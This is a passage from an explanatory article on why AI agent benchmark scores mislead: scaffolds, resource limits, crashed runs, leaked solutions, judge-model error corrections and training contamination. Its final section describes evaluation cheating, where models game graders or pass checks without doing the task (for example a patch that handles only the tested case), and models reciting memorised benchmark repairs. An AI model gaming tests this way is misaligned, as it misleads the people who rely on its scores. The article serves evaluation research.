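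Harnesses also limit the total work an agent can do on a task. *Errors and Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes limits on time, messages and tokens that end a model's attempt. Under a time limit, a slow connection leaves the agent fewer steps, so the score partly reflects connection and server speed. A token limit avoids that problem but disadvantages models that reason or read a lot. Epoch AI sets its limits on SWE-bench Verified so high (2 million tokens, plus 20 million re-read from a cache) that models reach them only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

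### Changing only the scaffold

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the largest single influence on an agent's score. It reports that switching the scaffold alone changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. In February 2026, the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. Scores rose significantly, so it re-ran the key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

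A scaffold that helps one model may hurt another. Kapoor and colleagues built their leaderboard, HAL, to run many models in the same scaffolds. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in a common scaffold on only two of HAL's nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with the SeeAct scaffold, which works from screenshots (42% to 37%), but lower with the Browser-Use scaffold (32% to 40%).

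Changing the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, can greatly change its score on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold on the HAL leaderboard. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, the model's page on that leaderboard, gives 33% with a general-purpose scaffold. Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and it scored 78%. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, HAL's team confirmed the result and raised it to 95% after fixing several grading errors. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowered the older Opus 4.1's score from 51% to 42%.

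The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run of 45 tasks for each of these combinations. Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could therefore be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 is hard to explain that way. HAL's team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back models that no longer need them.

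Some evidence favours the second explanation. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is roughly how long a task the model can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage over METR's own scaffolds for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5. One of METR's scaffolds is only a loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. If Opus 4.5 depended heavily on Claude Code, it should have done worse with that scaffold. The large effect on CORE-Bench may have more to do with an outdated scaffold than with any special quality of Claude Code.

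### More memory, higher score

When an agent writes and runs programs, the harness usually gives each attempt a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time. The software that manages containers takes two settings, how much to reserve for each container and the limit at which it kills the container.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends processor and memory amounts for each task. Anthropic initially set the recommended amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the hard limit, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores also did not match the official leaderboard, which runs on a more lenient system.

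For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic engineers ran the same Claude model on the same tasks in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. As the limits loosened, infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points in total (p < 0.01).

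The score did not rise in proportion to the fall in errors. Between 1x and 3x, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score stayed within the range of noise (p = 0.40) because most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Chance aside, the rest came from attempts that had failed at 3x without crashing.

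Anthropic concludes that extra resources fix problems with the test up to about three times the recommended amount, and make the test easier beyond that. With plenty of memory, an agent can install large software packages or run heavy test programs that would not fit under a tighter limit. One task asks for a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory. The memory limit can therefore determine which approach succeeds, and a ranking of models made at the recommended resources may not hold without a cap.

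The 3x boundary is approximate. The experiment did not detect a change between 1x and 3x (p = 0.40), but this does not show that there was none. Scores rose 6 points in total, almost 4 of them after 3x, so the scores at 1x and 3x probably differed by about 2 points. Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction, though its size varied, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

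The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where repairing a bug usually takes little memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and varied the memory up to five times the baseline. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserve and the ceiling separately, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of 3x achieves this. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards until evaluators document and match their setups. The team has also seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this effect.

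### What to do with a crashed run

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs, of which 70 pass, 24 fail and 6 crash. There are three common ways to turn these results into a percentage.

| Treatment of the 6 crashes | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Drop them | 70 / 94 | 74.5% |
| Run them again | (70 + 0 to 6) / 100 | 70% to 76% |

Dropping the crashes looks neutral, but it assumes that the crashed runs would have passed as often as the others. Write q for the share of them that would have passed if nothing had crashed. The pass rate without crashes would then have been

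(70 + 6q) / 100,

which equals 74.5% only if q is also 74.5%. If only one crashed run in ten would have passed, the result would be 70.6%, and dropping the crashes overstates it by almost 4 points. Anthropic's experiment suggests that q is low for memory crashes. In its logs, agents often explored, hit the memory limit and died without having been on the way to a solution.

Counting crashes as failures makes the score too low when something other than the model caused them. Companies that sell access to models limit how many requests a customer can send. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents neither retry nor report an error when they hit such a limit, so the harness records a wrong answer. They also had a judge model read transcripts from three benchmarks, and in roughly 40% of the failed tasks it found at least one obstacle in the setup, such as a crashed browser or a missing file.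 Those failures can't simply be counted as passes. On CORE-Bench, about 11% of the successful attempts also met an obstacle, and Kapoor and colleagues could not tell how many of the failed ones would have succeeded without it.

Rerunning is usually the best remedy for an outage, but it can give some attempts more chances than others. Suppose an agent picks at random between a method that always crashes and one that always passes. A single attempt passes half the time. If the harness allows three retries after a crash, the agent passes unless it picks the bad method four times in a row, so its pass rate is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Another agent whose bad method gives a wrong answer instead of crashing gets no retries and stays at 50%. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns of this bias and advises evaluators to check whether retried attempts have different results from the rest.

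Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error by default. An evaluator can instead set it to tolerate a certain share of errors and leave the affected attempts unscored, to retry those attempts, or to score them as they stand. The right choice depends on what caused the crash and what the evaluator wants to know. It is fair to count a crash as a failure if the agent's own choices exhausted a reasonable amount of memory, but not if a server went down. When Epoch AI compared the companies that sell access to models, it counted errors that persisted after three retries as failures because reliability was part of the comparison. When it tests the models themselves, it normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score.

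Some evaluators drop tasks that their machines can't run. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7's on 489. Epoch AI calculates that the 16 tasks it leaves out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only for a model that passed every other task and failed all 16. The real effect is probably tiny. Leaving out the same tasks would change a published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%.

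### Solutions in the prompt

Faults that raise scores are easier to miss than crashes and tight limits, which mostly lower scores, because people notice a score that looks too low. The USACO benchmark has 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming competition for students. HAL ran it in a scaffold that searches a store of past problems and their solutions and shows the model similar ones as worked examples. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* describes a fault in this search that put solutions to the test problems into the prompts.

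The harness supplied the answers, so the models did not have to look for a loophole. The fault was not obvious from the totals either. On HAL's *USACO* leaderboard, this scaffold scored 69.7% with GPT-5 (214 problems), 39.1% with DeepSeek V3 and 27.0% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a believable order for a stronger, a middling and a weaker model. If the models differ in how well they use a solution they have been shown, the order may be poor evidence of how well they solve the problems.

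While running HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found a similar fault in the agent that came with the official code for TAU-bench, the customer-service test. The agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The team had already spent $1,000 on runs when a judge model flagged the problem in the transcripts, and they discarded all the results from that agent.

### The model alone, or the model with its setup

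Some evaluators want to measure the model itself, even though the large effect of the setup suggests that a pass rate may describe only the combination of model, scaffold and machine that produced it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, has become the main test case for this disagreement.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, gave every model on its official leaderboard the same system prompt and no custom harness. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation wants the benchmark to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build a harness around it. Tests with Duke University support this concern. With a hand-crafted harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its builders already knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

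OpenAI argues that benchmarks never measure just the model. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the official harness dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The harness also discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model then scored 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official harness. These figures may not come from matched runs, since they imply a nearly fivefold gain and OpenAI's title claims a threefold one. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but comparing that with the new score is unfair unless Opus 5 gets equally favourable settings.

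The foundation has since published both kinds of result for a newer model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and summarises long conversations.

OpenAI is right that no setup is neutral. Someone has to decide what a model remembers between turns, and deleting its reasoning is as much a decision as keeping it. But the Duke result involves a strategy hand-built for a particular game. Preserved reasoning is useful in any game, while a score obtained with a hand-built strategy partly measures the knowledge of the people who wrote it. An evaluator can reasonably exclude the strategy and still let the model keep its reasoning. "The model alone" then means the model with general-purpose support, and a percentage is informative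 only if the evaluator describes that support.

How much to tailor the setup to each model depends on what the score is meant to show. Epoch AI considers a simple standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, and it warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test. To find out what the best systems can do, it recommends using leading products such as Claude Code. HAL's team started with common scaffolds because it assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled. After Opus 4.5's result on CORE-Bench, the team began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models.

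A common scaffold is riskiest when someone takes a low score as reassurance that a model lacks an ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with the common scaffold and 99.9% with a better one, so a reader who took the lower score as the limit of its ability would have been wrong by 37 points. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

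## Correcting a pass rate for a grader that makes mistakes

Epidemiologists often have to work out how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and raises false alarms. An evaluator who counts passes with an imperfect grader has the same problem and can use the same algebra. Two numbers describe the grader. Its *sensitivity* is the share of right attempts that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong attempts that it fails. The algebra suits any grader whose mistakes vary from attempt to attempt, though recent work applies it mainly to judge models. (A test that rejects every valid solution is a fault in the task, and the evaluator should repair it instead.)

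Write θ for the true pass rate, the share of attempts that are right, and p for the pass rate that the grader reports. The reported passes are the right attempts that the grader passes plus the wrong attempts that it passes by mistake:

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

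| True pass rate | Right attempts passed | Wrong attempts passed | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

A model that gets everything wrong still scores 30%. The score is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. Two models with true rates of 20% and 50% score 42% and 60%, so a 30-point gap shrinks to 18. The grader's errors multiply every gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a factor known as Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong attempts equally often.

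Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the reported 60%, that is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%.

### When the grader treats two models differently

As long as J is positive and the same two error rates apply to every model, the grader's mistakes compress the ranking but do not reorder it. They can reorder it if the rates depend on the model. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. The judge wrongly passes 10% of A's wrong attempts but 40% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more plausible. Then

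A: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 66%

B: 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 72.5%

and the weaker model leads by 6.5 points. Correcting each model with its own specificity recovers 70% and 65%. But an evaluator who pools the two models and uses their average specificity, 0.75, gets about 63% and 73%. The correction has then widened the false lead to 10 points, because it divides by J whether or not the gap is real.

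This happened with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two judge models scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded any lead for Gemma. Both judges graded Qwen's answers tolerably (J of 0.38 and 0.53) but were close to useless on Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18).

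Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference. A large difference is a good reason to distrust a shared correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the correction is accurate. On the mathematics questions, the two models' J values were statistically indistinguishable, and their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and again the intervals excluded zero.

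### Estimating the grader's error rates

Evaluators usually estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people grade a sample of attempts, the *calibration set*, and running the judge on the same sample. The estimated sensitivity is the share of attempts the judge passed among those that people marked right. The estimated specificity is the share it failed among those they marked wrong.

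Both estimates are uncertain, and the correction passes that uncertainty on to the final figure. For n attempts graded by the judge, with m₁ right and m₀ wrong attempts in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J².

If the judge from the table reports a 60% pass rate on 1,000 attempts, the usual formula, which ignores the judge's mistakes, gives 60% plus or minus 3 points. The true rate of 50% is well below that range. Correcting for the mistakes with 200 human labels, split evenly between right and wrong attempts, gives 50% plus or minus about 10 points. Running the judge on millions more attempts would only reduce the margin to about 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

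Those labels might be more useful without the judge. If people graded a random sample of 200 attempts and the evaluator reported the share that passed, the margin of error would be about 7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a better estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited judge verdicts and a true pass rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

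With few labels, the correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by how often their answers won on Chatbot Arena, using 100 random splits of the data. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores reproduced the human ranking in 86% of the splits, but after a correction calibrated on 10% of the data, the scores reproduced it in only 46%. When 40% of the data was used for calibration, the correction raised the share of splits with the right ranking from 61% to 75%. With a worse judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the raw scores never gave the right ranking, while the corrected scores gave it in 37% of the splits.

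Sometimes the formula returns an impossible value. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 should pass at least 30% of any large set of attempts, even if all of them are wrong. If it passes only 25%, the corrected rate is −8%. Lee and colleagues trim such values to 0% or 100%. A small overshoot may be chance, but a large one suggests that the judge's error rates on the test differ from those in the calibration set. An evaluator who reports only the trimmed figure hides that evidence. If J is close to zero, the formula divides by a very small number and the result is unreliable.

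### Other ways to use the human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human pass rate on the calibration set and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people pass 46% of the calibration set, while the judge passes 56% of it and 60% of the full set. The calibration set was apparently a little harder than the rest, so the evaluator adds the judge's 4-point difference to the human figure and reports 50%. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight that shrinks as the judge gets worse. If the judge is useless, the estimate stays close to the human pass rate instead of becoming unstable.

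Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on Chatbot Arena votes, treating people's choices as the truth and using a tenth of the votes (41 to 49) as labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless for estimating a win rate. PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide that contained the true rate about as often as they should. But the labeled votes alone would give intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points by the standard formula, so judges this weak (J from 0.14 to 0.46) seem to have added nothing.

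PPI++ also gave the best results on Fiedler's biology questions, though they were still not good. With the first judge, it correctly estimated that Gemma was ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not contain the true value.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, keep the judge's error rates in the calculation but limit them to plausible values. Their method finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the data most probable, using both the human-labelled attempts and the much larger set graded only by the judge. It searches only within limits set by the human labels. For example, if the judge passed 18 of the 20 attempts that people marked right, the search is limited to sensitivities from about 0.78 to 0.94 (a 75% credible interval). More labels tighten the limits. Shen and colleagues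 estimate failure rates, but the method works the same way for pass rates.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this *constrained likelihood* method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that treat all attempts alike. A version that sorts attempts by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. These figures correspond to reductions in the typical error of up to about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method also introduces some bias, and if its limits exclude the judge's real error rates, the estimate stays wrong however many more attempts the judge grades. Collecting a tenth more human labels would give about the same benefit as the simpler version, without that risk.

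### When the calibration set differs from the test

Evaluators often label a calibration set once and reuse it for later models. Whether this works depends on what has changed between models. Suppose the calibration set came from a weak model that was right 25% of the time, and the new model is right 50% of the time. The judge from the table passes 45% of the old model's answers, which is 20 points too high, and 60% of the new model's. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the same 20 points and gets 40%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50% because it uses the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers, which have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

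The advantage disappears if the judge treats the new model's answers differently, as the judges in Fiedler's biology comparison did. A new model may write longer answers or make subtler mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different groups of answers, such as short and long ones, and combining the results. This requires more labels because each group must contain enough right and wrong answers.

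Another approach is to estimate how much a judge favours a trait such as length and subtract that from its scores. But long answers may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes simulations in which this kind of correction helped less as the correlation between the trait and true quality rose. It began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on factors such as how biased the judge was. An evaluator therefore needs some human judgements of quality before deciding that a preference for length is a bias.

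### Why high agreement can be empty

Many evaluators defend a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people or with another grader. This can be misleading when almost everything passes, because two graders that pass every attempt without reading it agree 100% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

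κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), two graders each pass 90 of the same 100 attempts. Both pass 85 and both fail 5, so they agree on 90%. But two graders who each passed 90% at random would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If both graders pass everything, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

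Kappa depends on how common right answers are, as well as on the judge. The earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, agrees with the truth 80% of the time and has a kappa of 0.60 if half the attempts are right. If 95% are right, agreement rises to 89% but kappa falls to 0.34. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, which makes them more useful to report. The correction also requires both, and kappa cannot replace them.

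A high pass rate makes specificity hard to measure, because a random sample then contains few wrong attempts. Jarmak imagines 1,000 attempts, of which 20 have clear defects and 30 are borderline. A random sample of 100 will contain about two clear defects, and if the judge misses one of them, its estimated detection rate drops by 50 percentage points. She recommends deliberately sampling more of the rare kinds, for instance 40 routine passes, 40 borderline cases and 40 defects. Anyone who computes an overall figure from such a sample has to weight each group by how common it really is. (Showing that failures are very rare is harder still, since a judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.)

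### Changing the judge or its instructions

A correction applies only to one judge with one set of instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much that choice matters. Three judge models rated 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Messing varied the wording of the judges' instructions.

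| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Responses differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| A change of wording affects judges differently | 12.4% |
| A change of wording affects all judges alike | under 0.5% |

The three sources of variation that involve the judge add up to 73%. An evaluator who uses one judge and one wording sees none of this variation, and in Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the 95% intervals from a single judge and wording were about right for 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a value specific to that judge. Using three judges and three wordings on the safety responses would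 cut the standard error by about half at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats per judge would cost 120 times as much as a single run and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

The percentages probably don't carry over to other benchmarks. About 94% of the safety ratings were "safe", so the variation came from a small number of borderline responses. In the Chatbot Arena test, the target value was the average over all the judges and wordings, not a human verdict. If all three judges share a mistake, averaging their scores will produce a precise but wrong answer. There is some evidence that averaging also improves accuracy, because it raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges scored on a five-point scale.

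Messing found that rewording instructions without changing what they ask for has a small effect, but changing the grading standard can have a much larger one. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models mark a university computer vision exam, then told them to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit to a task that did not run correctly. For 14 of the 17 open models, the average error rose to at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them gave almost every student zero. On an exam from another course, the same instructions made ten of the models less accurate but seven more accurate, because most had been marking too generously. A prompt that makes a judge more accurate on one test may therefore make it less accurate on another.

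Changing the judge model can shift all the scores without changing how the tested agents rank. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes coding benchmarks that an AI agent at Meta builds from the company's own code changes. A judge model compares each tested agent's patch with the one the developers wrote, scores it from 0 to 100, and passes it if the score reaches a threshold. On two of these benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge scored the tested agents about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, but ranked them identically. These appear to be points on the judge's scale, not percentage points of the pass rate. The effect on the pass rate would depend on how many patches score close to the threshold, so Shahidi and colleagues say that the threshold has to be reset whenever the judge changes.

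The order held, which is encouraging, but the result covers only two benchmarks and two judge families, and Fiedler's biology comparison shows that a ranking can reverse.

Single verdicts were less stable than the ranking. Up to one in six flipped when the same judge graded the same work again. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was 0.81 for these repeats. The flips mostly averaged out, and repeat grading explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of judge explained 11% to 24%. It is therefore more useful to try a second judge than to grade everything twice with the same one.

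### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth, but human graders also disagree with each other. The physicists who re-examined rejected benchmark answers disagreed in more than a quarter of the cases that two of them reviewed. In the computer vision exam, two people independently marked each of 570 students, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The average difference was 0.85 points for some pairs of markers and 3.55 for others. The best model came within 1.64 points of the two markers' average. Habibullah and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the model, because averaging two markers cancels some of their errors.

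Even a low rate of human error can badly distort an estimate of specificity when most attempts are right. Suppose 90% of attempts are right, the judge is perfect, and people mislabel 5% of right and 5% of wrong attempts at random. In 1,000 attempts, they mark 95 of the 100 wrong ones as wrong, but also 45 of the 900 right ones. The judge passes those 45, so its specificity appears to be 95 / 140, or 68%. Its sensitivity appears to be 99.4%. With these figures, the Rogan–Gladen formula changes the judge's correct pass rate of 90% to 86%, the share that the human labellers would have passed, because it estimates how people would label the attempts.

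Random errors like these make a judge look less accurate than it is, while errors that the judge shares with the human labellers make it look more accurate. If a confident wrong answer fools both the labellers and the judge, the calibration set counts it as a correct pass, and more labelling by the same people won't reveal the problem. Running the code or having a specialist work out the answer independently can reveal it, because these checks don't rely on the same impression.

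A fault in the task can also look like an error by the judge. When engineers at Meta reviewed 58 of the judge's verdicts, they considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five were false fails, on tasks whose descriptions left out details found in the developers' own patch. If an evaluator used these verdicts to estimate the judge's sensitivity, they would be correcting for vague task descriptions, and the correction would no longer fit once someone rewrote the tasks.

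Jarmak advises having experts label the same sample independently, discuss their disagreements, revise the definitions and repeat the process on fresh cases. She cites a team of six annotators who did this until their kappa reached 0.88 before testing an automated grader. She also recommends keeping each expert's original label alongside the agreed one. If competent people still disagree after several rounds, there may be no single true pass rate to estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest that the target should then be the spread of human judgements.

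## Passes obtained without doing the task

If a model remembers a correct repair from training or finds it during the test, the patch will pass the tests, and a person who reads only the patch will accept it too. These passes are not grader errors, so correcting for the grader's error rates leaves them in the score. A model can also pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to test, as a `kernS` patch would if it recognised only the tested expression.

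Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models. They define *evaluation cheating* as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide it into *solution contamination*, where the model finds information that gives away the solution, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the scoring program without fulfilling the task's purpose. CAISI treats answers memorised in training as a separate problem, because a model can look up the answer to a task newer than its training data.

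### Repairs remembered from training

OpenAI began to suspect its own models when GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions do not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

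OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set. GPT-5 had access to each task's description, tests and original repair. Over 15 turns, it could change its approach and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the questioned model had revealed. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

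All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but some of the printed examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only a task's identification number and returned the substance of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers. That is hard to explain unless Gemini had been exposed to the task.

GPT-5.2 was given part of an issue's title and wrote the condition that the repair had added, including a check for a missing password that the title doesn't mention. But it put the condition a few lines too early, where it would reject any login that supplies the username under another name, such as `email`, so its answer isn't the exact repair that OpenAI says it is.

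Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The repair deleted those lines, so any model that attempts the task can read them in its working copy. The quotation proves that Opus 4.5 had seen Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the solution.

Probing of this kind can establish that a model saw a task in training, but not how much the exposure raised its score. A model that recites a repair after a string of leading questions might still have worked it out without memory in an ordinary attempt, and a model that can't recite it might still benefit from partly remembering a function name. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, so memory can have added at most that much on those tasks. It may have added less, because some of the passes may have come from good guesses about Django's conventions. Memory may also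 have helped on tasks outside the 31.

### How much memory adds

One check for copying is to compare passing patches with the original repairs. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, reports overlaps of about 0.1 for two leading models on its test-writing tasks, where 1 means identical. Word-for-word copying is therefore unlikely. The paper also notes that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation before releasing Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores.

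Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, explain why checking for memorization by comparing a model's repair with the developers' can mislead in both directions. A model may write the same short repair because the issue leaves almost no alternative, or it may remember the idea of a repair and write it differently. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) suggests repeating a task in separate sessions, on the theory that a remembered answer will stay the same while reasoning will produce variety. This test can also mistake reasoning for memory on easy bugs, since a competent model may find the one natural repair every time.

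Wu and colleagues instead use the history of the code to detect contamination. They class a task as contaminated if the project was in the model's training data and the repair was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. To test whether the project was in the training data, they give the model the beginnings of snippets that recur in that project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess, and count how many it completes exactly. On three open models with known training data, the method separated contaminated from clean tasks with an AUC of around 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1).

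For most of the leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the method leaves 174 clean tasks out of 500. The top submission passed 78.8% of the full set and 74.7% of the clean tasks. Across the top ten submissions, pass rates were 5.2% to 11.8% lower in relative terms on the clean tasks than on the full set. For the best GPT-4 submission, which used a model from 2023, the pass rate was 42.5% lower.

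Part of the fall is unrelated to memory, because the clean tasks are harder on average. The annotators estimated that tasks of one to four hours make up 14% of the clean set, compared with 8% of the full set. If the top submission had kept its original pass rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3% on the clean tasks. That accounts for 2.5 points of its 4.1-point fall and leaves 1.6 points for memory. For the submission with the largest fall, the same adjustment leaves 5.3 of the 8.3 points lost. Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks fell by more than 20%, but only 25 clean tasks are that long, and the top submission's drop amounts to about two tasks.

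Even the adjusted figures could be too low. A task counts as clean if developers have since rewritten or removed its repair, but a model may have learned about the repair from another source. For example, GPT-5.2 apparently learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes.

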